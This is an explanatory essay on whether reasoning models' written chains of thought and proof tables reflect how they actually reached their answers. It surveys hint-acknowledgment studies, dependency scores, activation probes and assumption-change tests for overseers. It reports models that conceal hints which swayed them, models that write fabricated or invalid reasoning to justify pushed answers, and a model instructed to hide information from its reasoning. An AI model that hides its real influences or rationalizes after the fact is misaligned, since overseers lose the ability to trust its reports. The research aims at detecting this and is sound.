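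When the push led to a wrong answer, the model wrote reasoning to support it. Some of that reasoning used false premises, some drew a conclusion that didn't follow, and a considerable share did both. A proof checker would reject any conclusion that didn't follow. It would accept a valid argument from false premises, but those premises would be in the last line's assumption set, where a reviewer could find them. If the model had chosen a correct answer first and then written a valid proof of it from true premises, neither the checker nor the reviewer would detect that the answer came before the proof.

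An overseer can't tell from the text alone how a model reached its answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a training method that shows why. One problem is to find the fewest swaps that would make the digits of 10001111001110 alternate, or to answer −1 if this is impossible. The answer is −1 because the string has eight ones and six zeros, swaps don't change those numbers, and in an alternating string they differ by at most one. The researchers trained one model on ordinary solutions to such problems, and another on the same solutions but with prompts that gave away the answer and asked for plausible reasoning. A checker would give both sets of solutions the same verdict because their text was identical.

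The Epistemic Stability Index also doesn't measure whether a model's written steps match what produced its answer. It compares the steps with the model's later judgments of them.

### Do models mention what influenced them?

The best-known measurements of faithfulness use hints. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favors option C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers look for any mention of the hint in its chain of thought.

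Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* to test whether models acknowledge hints that change their answers. According to Young (2026) in *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time in that test, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young ran the same kind of test with 498 questions on 12 open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size.

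The rates also vary with the type of hint and the method of counting. Models acknowledged 53.9% of hints appealing to a user's or expert's opinion, and 35.5% of hints relying on consistency. When Young classified the same 10,276 responses in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, according to a keyword count, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. A proof table is usually part of the final answer, so this gap suggests that the table would be a poor place to look for such influences.

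The assumption column lists what supports a conclusion, not what caused the model to write it, so it doesn't show whether a hint influenced the answer. Suppose a hint favors answer C, C is correct, and the model writes a valid proof of it from the facts in the question. The proof doesn't need the hint, so the hint correctly appears in none of its assumption sets. If C is wrong, the table must contain an invalid step or a false assumption, which someone can find, but the table still won't show the hint.

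*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these tests are too strict because a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Similarly, a person who rechecks a sum after seeing someone else's answer may describe the new calculation accurately without mentioning what prompted it.

### Comparing the cited steps with the model's predictions

A newer approach tests whether a model relies on the steps that its argument relies on. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, first have a strong language model identify the earlier steps that each step needs, which gives a graph of cited lines. They then measure how well the original model can predict the words of each step in three conditions: when it sees all the earlier steps, when it sees only the cited ones, and when it sees only the problem. Let

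- D₁ be the change in its predictions when the uncited steps are hidden, and
- D₂ be the further change when the cited steps are hidden too.

The unfaithfulness score is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). It is 0 if the uncited steps make no difference, and it rises as the model relies more on steps that its argument doesn't need.

To test the score, the researchers gave Qwen3-30B extra information and told it not to mention that information in its reasoning. The table shows average scores in percent, for the final answer alone and for the whole solution. 2WikiMultiHopQA contains questions that combine several facts.

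| Extra information | MATH, answer | MATH, whole | 2WikiMultiHopQA, answer | 2WikiMultiHopQA, whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.14 | 17.65 | 5.45 | 25.97 |
| The answer, with an expert's approval | 5.01 | 17.24 | 7.73 | 24.22 |
| An outline of the solution | 3.40 | 18.92 | 6.08 | 32.84 |

As the researchers had predicted, a secret answer mainly raised the answer's score, and a secret outline mainly raised the whole solution's score. Most of the differences are only a point or two, so an overseer probably couldn't use them to detect a hint in a single response.

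The faithfulness score had no consistent relation to whether the answer was correct, so an overseer can't infer faithfulness from accuracy. The score for the final answer tended to be higher when the model was less certain of that answer, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. The score for the whole solution had no clear relation to the model's certainty about the final answer.

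The score has two weaknesses for this purpose. It depends on predicting exact words, so it probably counts harmless influences, such as a variable name that the model copied from an uncited step. It also measures only dependence between written steps. An overseer worries most about a model that reached its answer from the problem alone. In that case, hiding the steps would barely change the model's prediction of the answer, so D₁ and D₂ would both be close to zero and their ratio would mean little.

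Three training methods tested on MATH all left Qwen3-4B more unfaithful than the 17.3% it started with. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions raised unfaithfulness to 19.8%. Adding a term that rewards reliance on the cited steps brought it to 19.7%, and also deleting steps that didn't lead to the answer brought it to 18.3%.

Other measures test whether the model's answer changes after an intervention. Contextual measures alter the written reasoning, while parametric measures make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that the two kinds are related but asymmetric, so a good result on one can't substitute for a result on the other.

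### Looking for the graph inside the model

Halvorson calls the lines of a proof, together with their citations, the proof's citation graph. The graph has no loops, so it is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) looked for such graphs in models' internal activations.

Their main test used ProofWriter, whose problems come with proofs. For each statement in a proof, the researchers gave a model the problem followed by that one statement, without the worked solution, and recorded its activations. They trained simple linear probes to predict three things:

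- **Depth:** how far along the proof the statement comes.
- **Distance:** how many steps separate two statements.
- **Adjacency:** whether one statement directly supports the other.

In Qwen3-14B, all three predictions were best in the middle layers, at around layer 25. They were much worse when the model saw the statement without the problem, or when the probe used only the words. Shuffling the correct labels made them almost useless. As the model wrote, the graph became easier to recover in solutions that ended correctly, while ease of recovery hardly changed in those that ended wrongly.

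These results show that information about the proof is present, but a model might never use it. To test this, Zhong and colleagues altered Qwen3-4B's activations partway through a solution to bring them closer to the correct graph. They continued each of 121 problems that the model had got wrong three times. Without any change, 47 of the 363 continuations were correct, compared with 63 after one change and 73 after three. The changes barely affected solutions that had originally been right.

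This is some evidence that the graph matters to the model's reasoning. But the researchers calculated each change from the correct proof, so the changes may have helped in ways other than repairing the dependencies. The probes also tested for the dataset's proof, not the citations the model wrote. A model could represent the dataset's graph well and still write a table with different citations.

A probe could show that a table is faithful only if it could distinguish between two valid proofs of the same conclusion and identify the one the model was using. Such pairs are common. *Proofs Without Nominals* (2026) lists the axioms used in computer-checked proofs of Gödel's argument for the existence of God, and proofs of the same statement sometimes use different axioms. Even a perfect match would cover only the statements in the graph, which do not include an expert's hint.

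### Changing an assumption and asking again

The assumption column suggests a more direct test, which needs no access to a model's activations. If a model's answer rests on an assumption, changing that assumption should usually change the answer. In the work-schedule puzzle, "Ann works on Monday" rests on all three clues, while "Ann does not work on Wednesday" rests only on clues 1 and 2. Suppose clue 3 now reads "Cal does not work on Wednesday" instead of "Cal does not work on Monday":

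| Question | Correct answer after the change | What a different answer would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Which day does Ann work? | Tuesday; it was Monday | If the model still gives Monday, it may not have used clue 3 |
| Does Ann work on Wednesday? | No, as before | The answer depended on clue 3, although its assumption set omits it |

A careful version of the test would go like this:

1. Change one assumption in the last line's set, and use a solver to find the new correct answer.
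2. Give the model the altered problem in a fresh conversation, without its old table, and repeat this several times.
3. Change something outside the set as well. The answer should stay the same.

The solver is necessary because an answer can have more than one proof. If another premise also implied that Ann works on Monday, the answer should stay the same when clue 3 is removed, even if the model had relied on that clue. De Kleer's labels would show this directly because they list every independent set of supporting assumptions.

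Replacing an assumption is also more informative than deleting it. Without clue 3, the puzzle has two solutions, and a model that answers "Monday" might be guessing, remembering a similar puzzle or supplying the missing clue itself. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) reports that strong models may answer confidently even when a necessary condition has been removed, and in one example a model gave the answer to the original question.

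The closest published experiments don't use an assumption set to choose what to change. *Pause or Fabricate?* (2026) describes a program that deletes a random sentence containing a number from a word problem, asks a model whether the rest is still solvable, and labels the sentence essential if it isn't. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) does something similar with puzzles in which people work out an unfamiliar language from translated examples. In one puzzle, only one example contains the Pali word for "is", and deleting that example makes two of the questions unanswerable. In another, the deleted example was redundant. Both methods identify what the problem needs, which a solver could do for a formal table, but not what a model lists as used.

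*Position* (2026) comes closer to that. It tests a model by taking the factors described as decisive in a chain of thought, changing them in the prompt, and checking whether the model's behavior changes as its reasoning implies. The assumption set on the table's last line would already list such factors, more precisely than a list extracted from prose.

An overseer can also alter the reasoning instead of the problem, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), changing or removing a single step rarely made a meaningful difference, because the model could recover the answer from other steps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) replaces a step with a wrong one and lets the model continue, which also allows it to correct the error. An unchanged answer may therefore mean that the step was redundant,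 that the model repaired it, or that the model never depended on its written reasoning.

A changed answer is also ambiguous. If the model correctly moves Ann to Tuesday, its answer must depend on clue 3, but it could have used the clue in a different argument from the one in its table. The test is therefore better at exposing an unfaithful table than at confirming a faithful one.

### When the actual process matters

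None of this may matter for a mathematical proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann proof because the statement is right, the code compiles and proves that statement, and the proof is valid. They did not consider how Claude found it. The theorem would be just as true if Claude had guessed a crucial lemma and proved it later. An overseer who wants to know only whether the club can afford its refunds can likewise ignore how the model found the 40-line argument.

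When a model makes decisions, an overseer usually also wants to know how it will treat the next case. Suppose a model handles refund claims for a club and rejects Ann's. Its table derives the rejection from two true assumptions, that claims close after 30 days and that Ann applied on day 31. The model then approves Bob's claim, also from day 31, with an equally valid table that relies on the club's right to make exceptions. Each table justifies its decision, but neither explains why the model treated the two claims differently. The overseer can test whether the model was responding to the claimants' names by resubmitting Ann's claim under Bob's name. Neither decision rests on an assumption about the claimant's name, so changing it should not change the result.

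A model's report of its motives is even harder to check. If a model deletes a file and explains that the disk was full, a table can prove that a full disk permitted the deletion. But "I deleted the file because the disk was full" is a claim about the model itself. It could enter the table only as an assumption, which depends on nothing but itself, so a checker would have nothing to test it against.

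As Young recounts, Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can still help an overseer monitor a model even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and other evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. By that standard, a table is most informative when the model works out its answer in the table. If the model reasons freely first and fills in the table afterwards, it doesn't need the table to get the answer, and rewarding verified steps wouldn't change that.
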